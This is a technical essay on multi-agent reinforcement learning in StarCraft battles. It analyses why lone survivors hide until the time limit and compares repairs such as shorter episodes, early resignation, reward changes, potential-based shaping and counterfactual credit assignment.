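A survivor that hides wastes training samples, whatever causes the hiding. A sample is one time step of play, and researchers usually give each algorithm a fixed number of them.

Suppose a team has lost a battle by step 40, but one survivor hides until the time limit at step 150. Of the 150 samples, 110 (73%) come after the outcome is settled. If half of all episodes go this way and the rest end at step 60, the average episode lasts 105 steps, and 55 of those (52%) are wasted. More generally, if a share f of episodes ends in hiding, the wasted share of samples is

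110f ÷ (150f + 60(1 − f))

The wasted share of samples is 16% when one episode in ten ends in hiding, and 70% when nine in ten do. When half of the episodes end in hiding, a million samples contain about 9,500 battles. They would contain 20,000 if every lost battle stopped at step 40, so hiding more than halves the number of battles the team can learn from.

These inputs are invented. In Yoo and colleagues' battle with the lone Hydralisk, up to 75% of the samples were wasted, but the actual waste is unknown without a count of such battles.

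### Why wasted samples can also do harm

*GameSmith* (2026), a paper on training language models through games, explains why a policy learns so little from settled states. If every available action leads to the same return, the expected update to the policy is zero. Only random noise remains, which averages out but can disturb learning in the meantime.

A battle can be unwinnable without being settled in this sense. Under SMAC's default reward, the last Marine from the earlier calculations can still earn 20 points by attacking, so it can learn something from samples collected near the enemy. It mostly can't learn from samples collected in a far corner, where every move earns nothing.

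Samples from hiding survivors still take up space in QMIX's replay memory, which stores past episodes and supplies random batches for training. If they make up 52% of the stored samples and the algorithm averages its error over all samples, less than half of each update concerns the useful part of the battle. For a similar reason, *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to walk and do flips, ended episodes when a character fell. Without this rule, the early data would consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground, and the network would devote much of its capacity to modelling them.

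In SMAC, the hiding samples may also lead agents to undervalue useful positions. A decoy far from its teammates can have observations similar to a lone survivor's, so if most samples with such observations come from lost battles, an agent may learn that being alone is worthless.

The clearest experiment on wasted samples used a single agent. *The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent for a million steps in mazes with long, unproductive branches. The ordinary agent had to finish every episode, and its score stalled at about 60 out of 100 as the mazes got longer. An agent that could abandon familiar, unpromising episodes kept nearly the same score in all three mazes, and its replay memory held far fewer samples that both had a low value and offered little more to learn. But abandoning an episode also lets the agent start a new one sooner, so the comparison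 doesn't show how much of the gain came from a cleaner memory and how much from extra attempts.

### Adaptive Episode Length Adjustment

Yoo and colleagues' method, Adaptive Episode Length Adjustment (AELA), starts training with short episodes and lengthens them as the team learns. It relies on the fact that a team is more likely to be in a dead end later in an episode, so it doesn't need to recognise dead ends, which would be hard with so many possible states and joint actions.

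Yoo and colleagues call a state secure if at least one policy can still reach the goal from it, and a dead end otherwise. If d(k) is the chance that a team falls into a dead end at step k after avoiding one until then, the chance that it is still secure at step l is

S(l) = (1 − d(1)) × (1 − d(2)) × … × (1 − d(l))

Each further step multiplies the chance of still being secure by a number no greater than 1, so the chance can't rise with time. This is the paper's lemma.

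So, for a fixed number of samples, shorter episodes contain at least as many secure states. If half of all battles reach a dead end at step 40 and the other half stay open until step 150, 63% of the samples from full-length episodes are secure. Cutting every episode at step 60 raises this share to 83%, and cutting at step 40 raises it to 100%.

According to a second theorem, fewer dead-end samples also mean lower regret, which is the gap in total reward between the best policy and the team's. The theorem assumes the reward for reaching the goal is larger than the total reward over any stretch of the episode. SMAC's default reward doesn't satisfy this assumption, since damage in the earlier example with eight enemies was worth six times as much as victory.

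Another weakness of the proof is that Yoo and colleagues define the probability of visiting dead ends as the share of samples that come from them, but then use the same symbol for the chance of entering one at each step. Shorter episodes lower the share without necessarily making the team better at avoiding dead ends. The theory therefore supports the claim about samples, but the evidence that teams play better comes from the experiments.

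AELA decides when to lengthen episodes by checking how strongly the agents prefer some actions to others. It turns each agent's action values into probabilities, with higher-valued actions getting higher probabilities, and calculates their entropy:

H = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

Entropy is high when an agent rates its actions about equally and low when it clearly prefers one. After each training update, the algorithm adds up the entropies for all agents and time steps in the batch. In most scenarios it collects 300 of these totals and fits a straight line to them. If the line slopes down, the algorithm raises the episode limit by one step, up to the task's normal limit. It then collects another 300 totals.

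This makes the limit grow slowly. Suppose training on 6h_vs_8z begins with a limit of 50 steps per episode. The limit has to rise 100 times to reach 150, and each rise takes at least 300 episodes of about 100 steps on average, so reaching full length takes at least 3 million samples. Yoo and colleagues chose 300 so that most teams couldn't reach full length until about 80% of the way through training.

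The entropy measure adds up entropy across time steps instead of averaging it, so it can fall just because battles have become shorter, even if the agents are no more certain about what to do.

### What AELA achieved

Yoo and colleagues added AELA to VDN and QMIX and trained each version five times per SMAC map. They plotted the median win rates as curves but gave no exact figures for the hard maps.

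| Task | Without AELA | With AELA |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC 3m and 2s_vs_1sc (easy) | Win rate reaches nearly 100% | Nearly 100%, but sooner |
| SMAC 6h_vs_8z and corridor, with QMIX | Win rate close to 0 | Significantly higher |
| Predator-prey, penalty of 2 | Return rises more slowly | Return rises faster for VDN and QMIX |
| Predator-prey, penalty of 4 | Only VDN learns a good policy | Only VDN does, but sooner |

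In the predator-prey task, eight predators hunted eight prey. The team gained 10 points when at least two predators caught a prey together and received a penalty when one tried alone.

Yoo and colleagues attribute the improvement on the hard maps to ending episodes before the team spends long in dead ends like the lone Hydralisk's. This is plausible, but AELA also trains the network more often. The algorithms update the network once per episode with or without AELA, so halving the average episode length doubles the number of updates from the same number of samples. The experiments compare AELA only with the unmodified algorithms. Testing QMIX with full-length episodes and extra updates, and with a fixed short episode limit, would help separate the two effects.

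AELA reduces the number of samples spent on hiding, but it doesn't change why a team hides. Once the limit is back to normal, the last Marine faces the same choice as before, and a high ally-loss penalty still favours hiding. AELA may reduce hiding indirectly if more practice at the start of battles leaves fewer teams with a lone survivor.

The predator-prey results also suggest that shorter episodes don't prevent relative overgeneralisation. QMIX failed at the higher penalty with or without AELA, probably because short episodes contain the same penalised lone attempts as long ones.

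### What short episodes leave out

Some good plans take a long time to work. On 3s_vs_5z, the Stalkers have to kite the Zealots for at least 100 steps to win, so a team limited to 60 steps can't win. It can still learn from damage and kills under the default reward, but it would learn nothing under a sparse reward.

Short episodes do less harm when the task is repetitive. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. Each hop resembles the last, so 200 steps covered most of what the robot needed to learn. A battle with two units left is very different from its opening, so short episodes can leave out situations the team needs to learn from.

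Chess is more like a battle in this respect. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a program that learned by playing against itself. At one stage, its training data lacked endgame positions, and it had trouble turning winning positions into wins. This improved after Braun restored the missing positions, but several other things changed at the same time, so the gap may not have been the main cause.

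AELA eventually restores the late game, but perhaps only for the last fifth of training. The agents usually explore less by then, so it is harder for them to discover a new way to finish a battle.

### Ending hopeless battles early

Another way to save samples is to cut short only the battles that look lost. This tends to speed up training because more of the remaining samples come from states where actions still matter, according to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning rewards and behaviour from people.

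The difficulty is recognising a lost battle. Liu and colleagues' method compares the estimated value at each step with the median at the same step in recent episodes. It stops an episode if the value is too far below the median, but allows a larger gap when the agent still seems to have much to learn from the situation. If most of a team's recent battles ended in hiding, the median late in an episode is the value of hiding, so the method could fail to stop another episode with a hidden survivor.

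Game-playing programs use resignation instead. In the test games of *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), a game ended if both sides had put the loser's chance of winning below 5% for five turns. Braun also disables resignation in one game in five to measure how often the program would have resigned a game that it went on to draw or win. The program may use a resignation threshold only if it has at least 100 such observations and they give 95% confidence that no more than 2.5% of resignations would be wrong. By an exact binomial calculation, reaching that confidence takes about 120 observations without a mistake.

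This would still save many samples in the invented SMAC example. If four out of five lost battles ended at step 40 and the fifth ran to step 150, the average episode would last 61 steps instead of 105. A million samples would then contain about 16,400 battles.

But the check would fail if the same hiding policy played out the remaining battles. A team that hides never wins, so every resignation would look correct, even if attacking could have won some of the battles. Yoo and colleagues' definition of a dead end requires that no policy can win, so the attacking script or the stronger attacking team from the earlier diagnosis should play some of the continued battles.

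Recent methods for training language models use similar safeguards. *ESPO* (2026) doesn't stop any attempts until its value estimate has settled, because an untrained estimate would cause false stops. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ends an attempt when a separate model predicts the outcome with high confidence, and uses that prediction as the reward, but it lets some attempts in each group finish.

### How the end of an episode changes the incentive to hide

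Ending an episode early discourages hiding only if it leaves the team with less reward than continuing to hide would. In *DeepMimic*, ending the episode when a character fell discouraged falling because the character lost the reward it could have earned by staying up. A hidden survivor already earns nothing per step under the default reward, so ending its battle with a reward of zero takes nothing away.

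With an ally-loss penalty, ending the episode as soon as the last Marine is out of sight can make hiding more attractive. The enemy can't find the Marine later, so hiding becomes completely safe.

The ending matters more under SMAC's sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. One example is a lone survivor at step 38, with a discount factor of 0.99, for whom a fight would end almost immediately.

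| What happens if the survivor hides | Value of hiding | Fighting pays if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The battle ends at step 150 and counts as a defeat | −0.32 | 34% |
| A temporary limit ends it at step 60 and counts as a defeat | −0.80 | 10% |
| The battle ends at once and counts as a defeat | −1 | 0% |
| The battle ends with a reward of 0 | 0 | 50% |

Ending the battle at once and counting it as a defeat saves samples and removes the incentive to delay the loss. AELA's temporary limit would partly remove this incentive if reaching it counted as a defeat, but the effect would weaken as the limit grew.

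*DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or feedback, describes an error in which an algorithm incorrectly values the end of an episode at zero. The agent then learns to prolong the episode if ordinary steps bring positive rewards, and to finish early if they bring negative ones. A penalty for every step could therefore make a quick defeat attractive.

Rules for ending an episode also make algorithms harder to compare. According to the documentation of the imitation library, a hand-written ending rule reveals information about the reward. For example, in the simple control tasks MountainCar and CartPole, an algorithm can succeed just by learning whether the reward is positive or negative. A rule that counts hiding as a defeat also gives the team extra guidance, so a fair comparison would test every trained team under SMAC's original rules.

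### Is the time limit an interruption or a real end?

Pardo and colleagues distinguish time limits that belong to the task from those that only make training more convenient. If the limit belongs to the task, nothing after it counts, and the learning target for the last step is just that step's reward. If the limit is only for convenience, the target should also include the estimated value of continuing, as at any other step.

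SMAC's normal time limit is part of the task because a timeout counts as a defeat, but AELA's temporary limit is only an interruption, since the team will eventually have to play past it. Yoo and colleagues' algorithm doesn't specify how to value the last state before a temporary cut. If it treats the cut as a real end, the agents learn that later damage and victories are worth nothing, and may rush. If it adds an estimate of later rewards, that estimate can be poor because the team has never played past the cut.

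Treating SMAC's normal time limit as an interruption could make stalling worse under the sparse reward. If the programmer also left out the −1 for running out of time, the team would receive no penalty for hiding. With an ally-loss penalty, however, an interruption can reduce the incentive to stall if the enemy is still chasing the survivor, because the survivor can no longer escape the expected penalty by lasting until the limit.

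Mishandling time limits can also make a replay memory harmful. In a grid task with a 200-step limit, Pardo and colleagues found that larger memories badly slowed learning when the algorithm treated every timeout as a real end. When the algorithm instead included the value of continuing past the timeout, memory size hardly mattered. Some of the damage blamed on useless samples could therefore come from incorrect targets. AELA is especially vulnerable because its memory can contain episodes with different limits.

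### Giving agents a clock

When a time limit belongs to the task, the agents also need to know how much time is left, because the same position can have different values depending on it. *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for the widely used reinforcement-learning library Gymnasium, recommends this too. Most SMAC agents have memory and could learn to count steps, but giving them the remaining time is easier.

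Giving agents a clock can make them take more risks near the end. In one of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, a car has to travel nine places along a queue to reach an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward 50% of the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of causing a crash. An agent with a clock learned to overtake more when time was short, because staying in the queue earned nothing if the car missed the exit.

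But agents with a clock can also learn to stall more precisely. In another task, an agent earns 1 point for jumping into a trap, where it loses 1 point per step. The best plan is to wait and jump just before time runs out, which an agent without a clock can't learn.

The last Marine has a similar option at p = 0.5. A full attack loses 7.5 points on average, but attacking just before the time limit might deal 10 points of damage and take 10, for a net gain of 5. With a clock, the Marine could learn to hide for most of the battle and fire a few shots at the end, which would waste almost as many samples and still lose the battle.

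### Choosing which samples to learn from

Prioritised replay leaves the battles unchanged and gives some stored samples more weight in training. Mei, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MAC-PO*, derived such weights for teams. In practice, their method multiplies three factors:

- **The prediction error.** A sample counts more if the estimated value is far from its learning target.
- **Closeness to the best value.** A sample counts more if its estimated value is close to a separate estimate of the best achievable value.
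- **The agents' choices.** A sample counts most if one agent takes an action that is unlikely under its current policy, while all the others take likely ones.

Once the team has learned that hiding is worth 0, the prediction error for a hidden survivor is close to 0, and so is the whole weight. Training can then focus on earlier parts of the battle, but the survivor still has to play out its 110 steps, so this doesn't save any samples.

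Mei and colleagues' method beat the next-best team-learning algorithm by 11% on the SMAC map 3s_vs_5z, 4% on 5m_vs_6m and 16% on MMM2. On MMM2, the final win rate fell by 18% without the factor for the agents' choices, by 15% without the prediction error and by 10% without the closeness factor. Ignoring settled states therefore probably accounts for only part of the benefit, and the researchers didn't measure how often units hid.

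Changing the weights can change the agent's estimate of an action's reward, even though it doesn't change the reward a policy earns. Suppose the last Marine wins 1% of its attacks at p = 0.5. Counting only the victory bonus, an attack earns 192.5 points if it wins and −7.5 if it fails, or −5.5 on average, so hiding is better. A rare win produces a large prediction error, so it gets a large weight. If each outcome's weight is proportional to its error, the estimated value of attacking settles at about +11, and the Marine learns to attack.

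The same effect can work in the other direction. An attack that gains 30 points 90% of the time and loses 100 points the other 10% gains 17 points on average. With these weights, the attack's estimated value settles at −2.5, so the team learns to hide even though fighting earns more.

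## Which changes to the team reward bring agents back into the fight?

Changing the reward is a more direct way to bring agents back into the fight than reweighting stored samples. When the last Marine has no chance of winning, it receives 20 − 55p for attacking and 0 for hiding, where p is the ally-loss penalty. A change to the reward has to raise the value of attacking or lower the value of hiding.

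### Removing the penalty for losses

The simplest fix is to set p to zero, as SMAC's default reward does. Even a hopeless attack then earns more than hiding. Many researchers train this way, for example in *Imagine, Initialize, and Explore* (2024) and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The best evidence for this fix is *UneVEn*'s comparison of VDN and QMIX with and without the penalty.

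However, without a penalty for deaths, the team has less reason to protect its own units. On the map 8m, a victory earns 640 raw points under the default reward whether eight Marines survive or one does. With the penalty at p = 0.5, seven deaths would subtract 192.5 points. Without it, agents still gain by protecting a Marine that can deal more damage or help to win, but this incentive weakens once victory is certain. That matters if the survivors have another task after the fight.

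A smaller penalty, such as p = 0.2, is a compromise. The last Marine's hopeless attack then earns +9, and each healthy Marine's death still subtracts 11 points. But a Marine that could deal only 5 points of damage before dying would hide at any p above 0.09, so any penalty large enough to be useful will make Marines hide in some positions.

### Paying for attacks

In *REMAX*, Ryu, Shin and Park (2022) added a reward for attacking, to encourage agents to fight "rather than running away". They trained three Marines to fight three others on a version of SMAC that gave rewards only at the end of the episode: +1 for victory, −1 for defeat and +1 for attacking.

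Ryu and colleagues don't specify how many attacks earn the reward. If one attack is enough, a team that attacks and loses scores 0, while a team that never fires scores −1, assuming a timeout counts as a defeat. This gives an inexperienced team a reason to engage even if it always loses. But a Marine that has already fired can't earn the reward again, so the reward won't bring it back to the fight after its teammates die.

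If every attack earns +1, survivors have a reason to return to the fight, but the team also gains by prolonging it. If a win adds 1 and a loss subtracts 1, a team that fires 20 shots and loses earns 19, while one that wins after 15 shots earns 16. SMAC's default reward mostly avoids this problem because it is based on damage, and the enemy's health limits the total damage unless shields regenerate. An attack reward is therefore most useful when the team would otherwise be rewarded only for the result. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls learning from wins and losses alone prohibitively hard on most SMAC tasks.

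*REMAX* is mainly a method for choosing useful starting positions for training battles. Ryu and colleagues designed it to avoid hand-made rewards for exploration, but they still added a reward for attacking to discourage agents from running away. Its teams won more often than those trained with three other methods. The effect of the attack reward is unknown because Ryu and colleagues don't report a test without it.

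### Charging for time outside combat

With a per-step penalty, an agent loses more reward the longer it hides. *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) uses such a penalty to train IC3Net, a method in which agents learn when to send messages to each other. In the paper's StarCraft task, ten Marines start apart and have 60 steps to find and kill three Zealots. Each agent loses 0.01 reward for every step it spends outside combat.

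The step cost adds up to at most 0.6 per episode, compared with a victory bonus of 15, so it can decide between two nearly equal options but can't outweigh a large loss. Teams trained with it won between 52% and 88% of their battles, depending on the algorithm, but Singh and colleagues don't compare these results with teams trained without it.

The last Marine would need a larger per-step penalty relative to its other rewards. With 112 steps left and no discounting, a hopeless attack becomes better than hiding only when the penalty exceeds 0.067 raw points per step at p = 0.5, or 0.31 at p = 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, these thresholds rise to 0.11 and 0.52.

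A step cost that is too high makes a quick death better than a long fight. Suppose a team gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing or running out of time, and pays the step cost on every step. A careful fight takes 100 steps and wins 60% of the time. Rushing in gets everyone killed in 10 steps, and hiding lasts 150 steps. Without discounting, the expected returns are:

| Cost per step | Careful fight | Quick death | Hiding |
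|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.01 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| 0.02 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −4.0 |

With a penalty of 0.02 per step, the team earns the most reward by dying at once, even though it could win most of its battles. Before the penalty, fighting carefully earns 1.2 more than dying at once, but it takes 90 more steps, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 1.2/90, or about 0.013. For a beginner team that wins only 5% of its careful fights, the limit is about 0.001. A penalty that suits a trained team can therefore teach a beginner team to die quickly, and that team may never become good enough to benefit from a long fight.

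Penalizing only steps outside combat reduces this danger, but it requires a definition of combat. If that definition excludes the steps that Stalkers spend kiting Zealots on 3s_vs_5z, the penalty discourages the tactic they need to win.

A shared team reward also makes it hard to penalize units for leaving the fight. Penalizing the team only when nobody is fighting lets a unit leave early without penalty as long as its teammates fight on, but penalizing the team for each absent unit also penalizes it for using helpful decoys.

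Penalties that grow over time need even more care. In Singh and colleagues' traffic task, cars have to cross a junction without colliding. A car loses 0.01 on its first step there, 0.02 on its second and so on, and it loses 10 for a collision. In the hardest version, which lasts up to 60 steps, a car that has waited for 45 steps has lost 10.35, more than it would have lost in a collision.

### Penalising movement into empty space

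Shao, Zhu and Zhao (2018), in *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning*, penalised units for moving in a direction where there were no units from either side. The penalty is 0.5 in their first task, where three Goliaths, which shoot from a distance, fight six Zealots. A Goliath also earns reward for damage and loses reward when it is hurt, with a further penalty of 10 for each Goliath destroyed. These rewards are largely individual, though the Goliaths share one policy.

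Shao and colleagues say the movement penalty had an impressive effect on learning, but they show this only in a graph of win rates. Early in training, the Zealots quickly destroyed the Goliaths. The Goliaths then learned to run away, because damage reduced their reward, and the battles became longer. With more training, they stopped fleeing and learned to attack, and the battles became shorter again. They won no test battles before 1,400 training episodes but reached a win rate of 100% after 3,000.

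The trained Goliaths still tended to move to the edge of the map to avoid enemies, and they sometimes failed to help their teammates in time. The discount factor of 0.9 may be part of the reason. With that factor, losing 0.5 on every future step adds up to a discounted loss of at most 5, half the penalty for a destroyed unit. A Goliath about to die could therefore lose less by running for the rest of the battle.

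The rule also has loopholes. Two retreating Goliaths can move towards each other without a penalty. A Goliath that chooses to attack stays where it is, so it can apparently wait in an empty corner without a penalty by choosing to attack when nobody is in range.

A stronger movement penalty could discourage good tactics. The Goliaths learned to hit and run, which requires backing away between shots, and they drew the Zealots apart to fight them in smaller groups. A penalty of 0.5 was small enough to allow these useful retreats, but it also allowed some useless ones.

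Shao and colleagues then used the trained Goliaths as the starting point for a battle against 20 Zerglings. Battles stayed between 200 and 400 steps long throughout training, without the earlier rise, and the team again reached a 100% win rate. A team trained from scratch still won less than 60% of its battles after 4,000 episodes. Starting with agents already trained to fight may prevent the running-away stage without any change to the reward.

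### Charging survivors when time runs out

Another option is an explicit penalty for reaching the time limit. It lowers the value of hiding without changing the value of fighting, but discounting weakens it, as it does SMAC's −1 for defeat. With 112 steps left and a discount factor of 0.99, each point of the penalty lowers the value of hiding by only 0.32 points for the last Marine. A hopeless attack becomes the better choice only if the penalty exceeds 23 points at p = 0.5, or 108 at p = 1.

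A penalty this large creates a new problem near the end of the battle. At p = 1, the last Marine's death lowers the team reward by 55 points. If running out of time lowers it by 108, the Marine loses less by walking into enemy fire just before the limit, even if it never shoots.

A safer change would be to give each survivor at the time limit exactly the penalty its death would have brought. Without discounting, the last Marine then gets −55p for hiding and 20 − 55p for attacking. Attacking is better by 20 points whatever p is, and dying without dealing damage brings no advantage. With discounting at 0.99, hiding is worth −8.9 at p = 0.5, still slightly worse than the −7.5 for attacking. At p = 1, though, hiding is worth −17.8 and attacking −35, so the Marine would hide again, and the penalty itself still has to be reduced when p is high.

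Singh and colleagues' reward includes a harsher penalty of this kind. At the end of a battle, each agent loses points equal to three times its remaining health. If the team wins, the agent gets these points back along with the victory bonus. An agent that loses all its health during the battle loses only 1 point. If both rules measure health as a share of the maximum, an agent at full health that can't win loses 3 points by hiding until the end and 1 by dying. This discourages hiding, but it also gives agents a reason to die even when that doesn't help the team. Singh and colleagues don't test this penalty separately either.

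### Adding guidance without changing the best policy

The repairs so far can all change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, adds intermediate rewards without doing so. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. When the battle moves from state s to state s′, the team receives an extra reward of

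F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over the first two steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels out. The same happens over a whole episode, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows. After T steps,

new return = old return + γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

Because the first state doesn't depend on the policy, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount if the designer also sets the potential of every final state to zero. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this preserves the order of all policies. If hiding earned more than fighting before shaping, it still does, so shaping can't repair a reward whose best policy is to retreat.

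*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extended the result to several agents, each of which may have its own reward and potential. It proved that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, where a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. In any state, shaping lowers the value of all an agent's actions by the same amount, Φ(s), so the agent has no new reason to switch policies. The paper also proved that an added reward without this form can change the equilibria in some games.

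If the agents share one reward and one potential, the best joint policy also stays the same, because the formula applies to the whole team as it does to a single learner. But shaping also preserves bad equilibria. In the two-agent hunt, moving away together can remain an equilibrium because neither agent gains by trying to catch the prey alone. Shaping may still help the team learn to catch the prey together, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

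### Enemy health as the potential

A natural potential for a battle is the negative of the enemy's remaining health, so damage raises it. Suppose the last Marine faces enemies with 120 points of health in total, p is 0.5 and γ is 0.99. The Marine can deal 20 points of damage and die within five steps, or hide for the remaining 112 steps.

While the Marine hides, the potential stays at −120. The extra reward for each step is 0.99 × (−120) + 120 = +1.2, which appears to reward hiding. At the time limit, the potential changes to zero and the Marine receives another 120. After discounting, these extra rewards total exactly 120. The extra rewards for attacking follow a different pattern but also total 120, so hiding keeps its advantage of about 7.5 points.

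The result changes if the programmer forgets to set the final potential to zero:

| Potential | Total extra reward for attacking | Total extra reward for hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the enemy's remaining health, zero at the end | 120 | 120 |
| Minus the enemy's remaining health, not reset | 25 | 81 |
| Damage dealt from now on, not reset | 19 | 0 |

In the second row, the mistake makes hiding much more attractive. The third row adds 120 points to the potential in every state, and the same mistake brings the Marine back into the fight. This version works like an ordinary bonus for damage, without the guarantee. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers deliberately giving up the guarantee to speed up learning, but in a battle the designer would first have to check which policy becomes the best.

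Shaping is more useful when the reward already favours fighting but the agents haven't learned to fight. It helps by giving a team that would otherwise be rewarded only for winning some reward immediately after each successful hit. The benefit comes from the timing because, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* points out, if only reaching the goal earns reward and the final potential is zero, all episodes that miss the goal still have the same total return. A team that nearly won therefore gets the same total as one that hid. Algorithms that learn from individual steps can use the earlier rewards, while those that compare whole episodes gain much less.

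Lu and colleagues also cite Wiewiora's finding that suitable starting action values can have the same effect as shaping. Shaping can therefore give agents a better first guess about which states are promising, and they can still correct the guess if it is wrong.

### When there is no enemy in sight

The enemy's health cannot guide the team until the team has found the enemy. The attacking missions in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenges+* (2022) test this situation. Their stages have no precise rewards, and the team receives no reward until it meets the enemy. Better exploration improved the results, but the hardest mission remained unsolved.

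A survivor that has lost sight of the enemy faces a similar problem. A step penalty would discourage waiting without indicating where to go. A potential based on the distance to the nearest enemy would provide a direction, and the designer can calculate it from the simulator's full state during training. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, it won't make a hopeless attack more rewarding, but it can help the survivor find a fight worth joining.

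### Rewards that computers design

Researchers have also tried to automate reward design, including for teams that rarely receive rewards (*ARMS*, 2026). *ARMS* proves that two reward functions have the same Nash equilibria if, for each agent, they rank all possible sequences of events in the same order. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, where the same actions always have the same result.

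When the outcome of a battle is uncertain, the best decision depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. At both p = 0.5 and p = 1, the last Marine prefers winning to hiding, and hiding to dying in a failed attack. But if its chance of winning is 10%, it should attack at p = 0.5 and hide at p = 1.

*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the potential-based form, so its guidance shouldn't change the equilibria. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this holds even if the potential changes during training, though learning may speed up or slow down. Algorithms with a replay memory, such as QMIX, store rewards calculated from older potentials. They can recalculate the extra reward for each stored step using the current potential for the states before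 and after it, but their learning targets then keep changing.

Rewards written by language models usually lack such a guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studied them on structured tasks with rare rewards, where the generated rewards could include penalties for stagnation and bonuses for reaching milestones. The paper warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes. A one-time bonus doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which behaviour earns the most reward.

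Suppose a language model adds a bonus of 0.03 for each step a team spends near the enemy, on top of +1 for winning and −1 for running out of time. A team that stays near the enemy and wins at step 50 earns 2.5, while one that circles the enemy until time runs out at step 150 earns 3.5. The bonus was meant to stop the team from hiding, but it rewards the team for not finishing the battle, much like the retreat bonus in Nair and Karim's combat game.

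*Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) uses language models more narrowly, to pick out key states that guide exploration. The environment's own reward on the SMAC maps still depends only on eliminating every enemy, so a mistake by the language model might waste training time but wouldn't change what counts as success.

### An order for trying the repairs

Few of these changes have been tested separately, so their order here is based partly on the calculations above. Changes that are easy to make and unlikely to cause new problems come first.

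1. **Rescore recorded battles.** Before training again, calculate what the hiding team and a strong attacking team would earn under each proposed reward, using the discount factor from training. Include some quick deaths, because a repair can make those too attractive.
2. **Lower or remove the ally-loss penalty.** If the survivors matter, try a small penalty before returning to the standard 0.5.
3. **Correct the reward at the time limit.** Count a timeout as a defeat. If an ally-loss penalty remains, charge survivors what their deaths would have cost.
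4. **Add potential-based shaping if fighting already earns more.** Start with the enemy's health, or with distance if the team can't find the enemy, and set the final potential to zero.
5. **Add a small step cost outside combat.** Calculate the upper limit from the win rate of the current team rather than the win rate it might reach later, and check that kiting doesn't count as hiding.
6. **Try rewards for attacking or penalties for movement last.** They reward particular actions instead of results, so they are the easiest to exploit and the most likely to discourage a useful retreat. If they help a beginner, reduce them gradually and check that the team still fights without them.

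## Do individual credit, bolder exploration or attitudes to risk keep agents fighting?

If a team hides even though fighting would earn more, it can improve without a new reward. Some remedies therefore leave the team reward unchanged and change how the agents learn from it. They show each agent its own contribution more clearly, make it try promising actions more often, or change how much weight it gives to bad outcomes.

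### What the team would have earned otherwise

A difference reward compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had done something neutral, such as standing still:

Dᵢ = G(all actions) − G(the same actions, but agent i does something neutral)

Here G is the team reward. Suppose one Marine shoots an enemy for 10 points of damage while its teammate hides.

| Marine | Team reward | Team reward if this Marine had stood still | Difference reward |
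|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hider | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The hider no longer gets credit for the attacker's work, but this doesn't make attacking more attractive to it. If the hider had also shot for 10 points, the team reward would have risen from 10 to 20 and its difference reward from 0 to 10, a gain of 10 either way. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so it can't change which of the agent's actions is best.

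The difference reward removes the noise that teammates add to an agent's reward. By the earlier estimate, an agent in a team of 27 needs to try each action 864 times to recognise the better one. If the agents' contributions simply add up, the subtraction cancels the teammates' share exactly, and 32 tries of each action are enough in a team of any size.

Individual credit doesn't help with relative overgeneralisation. In the two-agent hunt, trying to catch the prey has a difference reward of r + p if the teammate also tries and −p if it doesn't. With r = 1, p = 2 and a teammate that tries a third of the time, the average is −1/3, as before, so each hunter still learns to move away even with perfectly accurate credit.

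Difference rewards are also hard to calculate. The simulator has to repeat each step once per agent, and a single step may be too short to show an action's effect. The Zealot that lures enemies away on the corridor map deals no damage while it runs, so its one-step difference reward is zero even if the lure wins the battle. To measure its contribution, the researcher would have to simulate the rest of the battle with and without the lure.

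### COMA's counterfactual baseline

COMA, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the second simulation with an estimate. Its critic learns a value Q for each joint action. To judge one agent's action, COMA subtracts the average value of everything that agent might have done, with its teammates' actions held fixed:

advantage = Q(actual joint action) − Σ π(a′) × Q(the same joint action, but agent i does a′)

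The sum runs over the agent's possible actions a′, and π(a′) is the probability that it chooses each one.

Suppose a Marine attacks 10% of the time and hides 90%. Given its teammates' actions, the critic estimates the battle's value at 50 if the Marine attacks and 30 if it hides. The average is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 30 = 32, and subtracting it gives attacking an advantage of +18 and hiding −2. Without the subtraction, both numbers would be positive, and training would make hiding more likely every time the Marine hid. Training would still favour attacking on average, but only after many samples.

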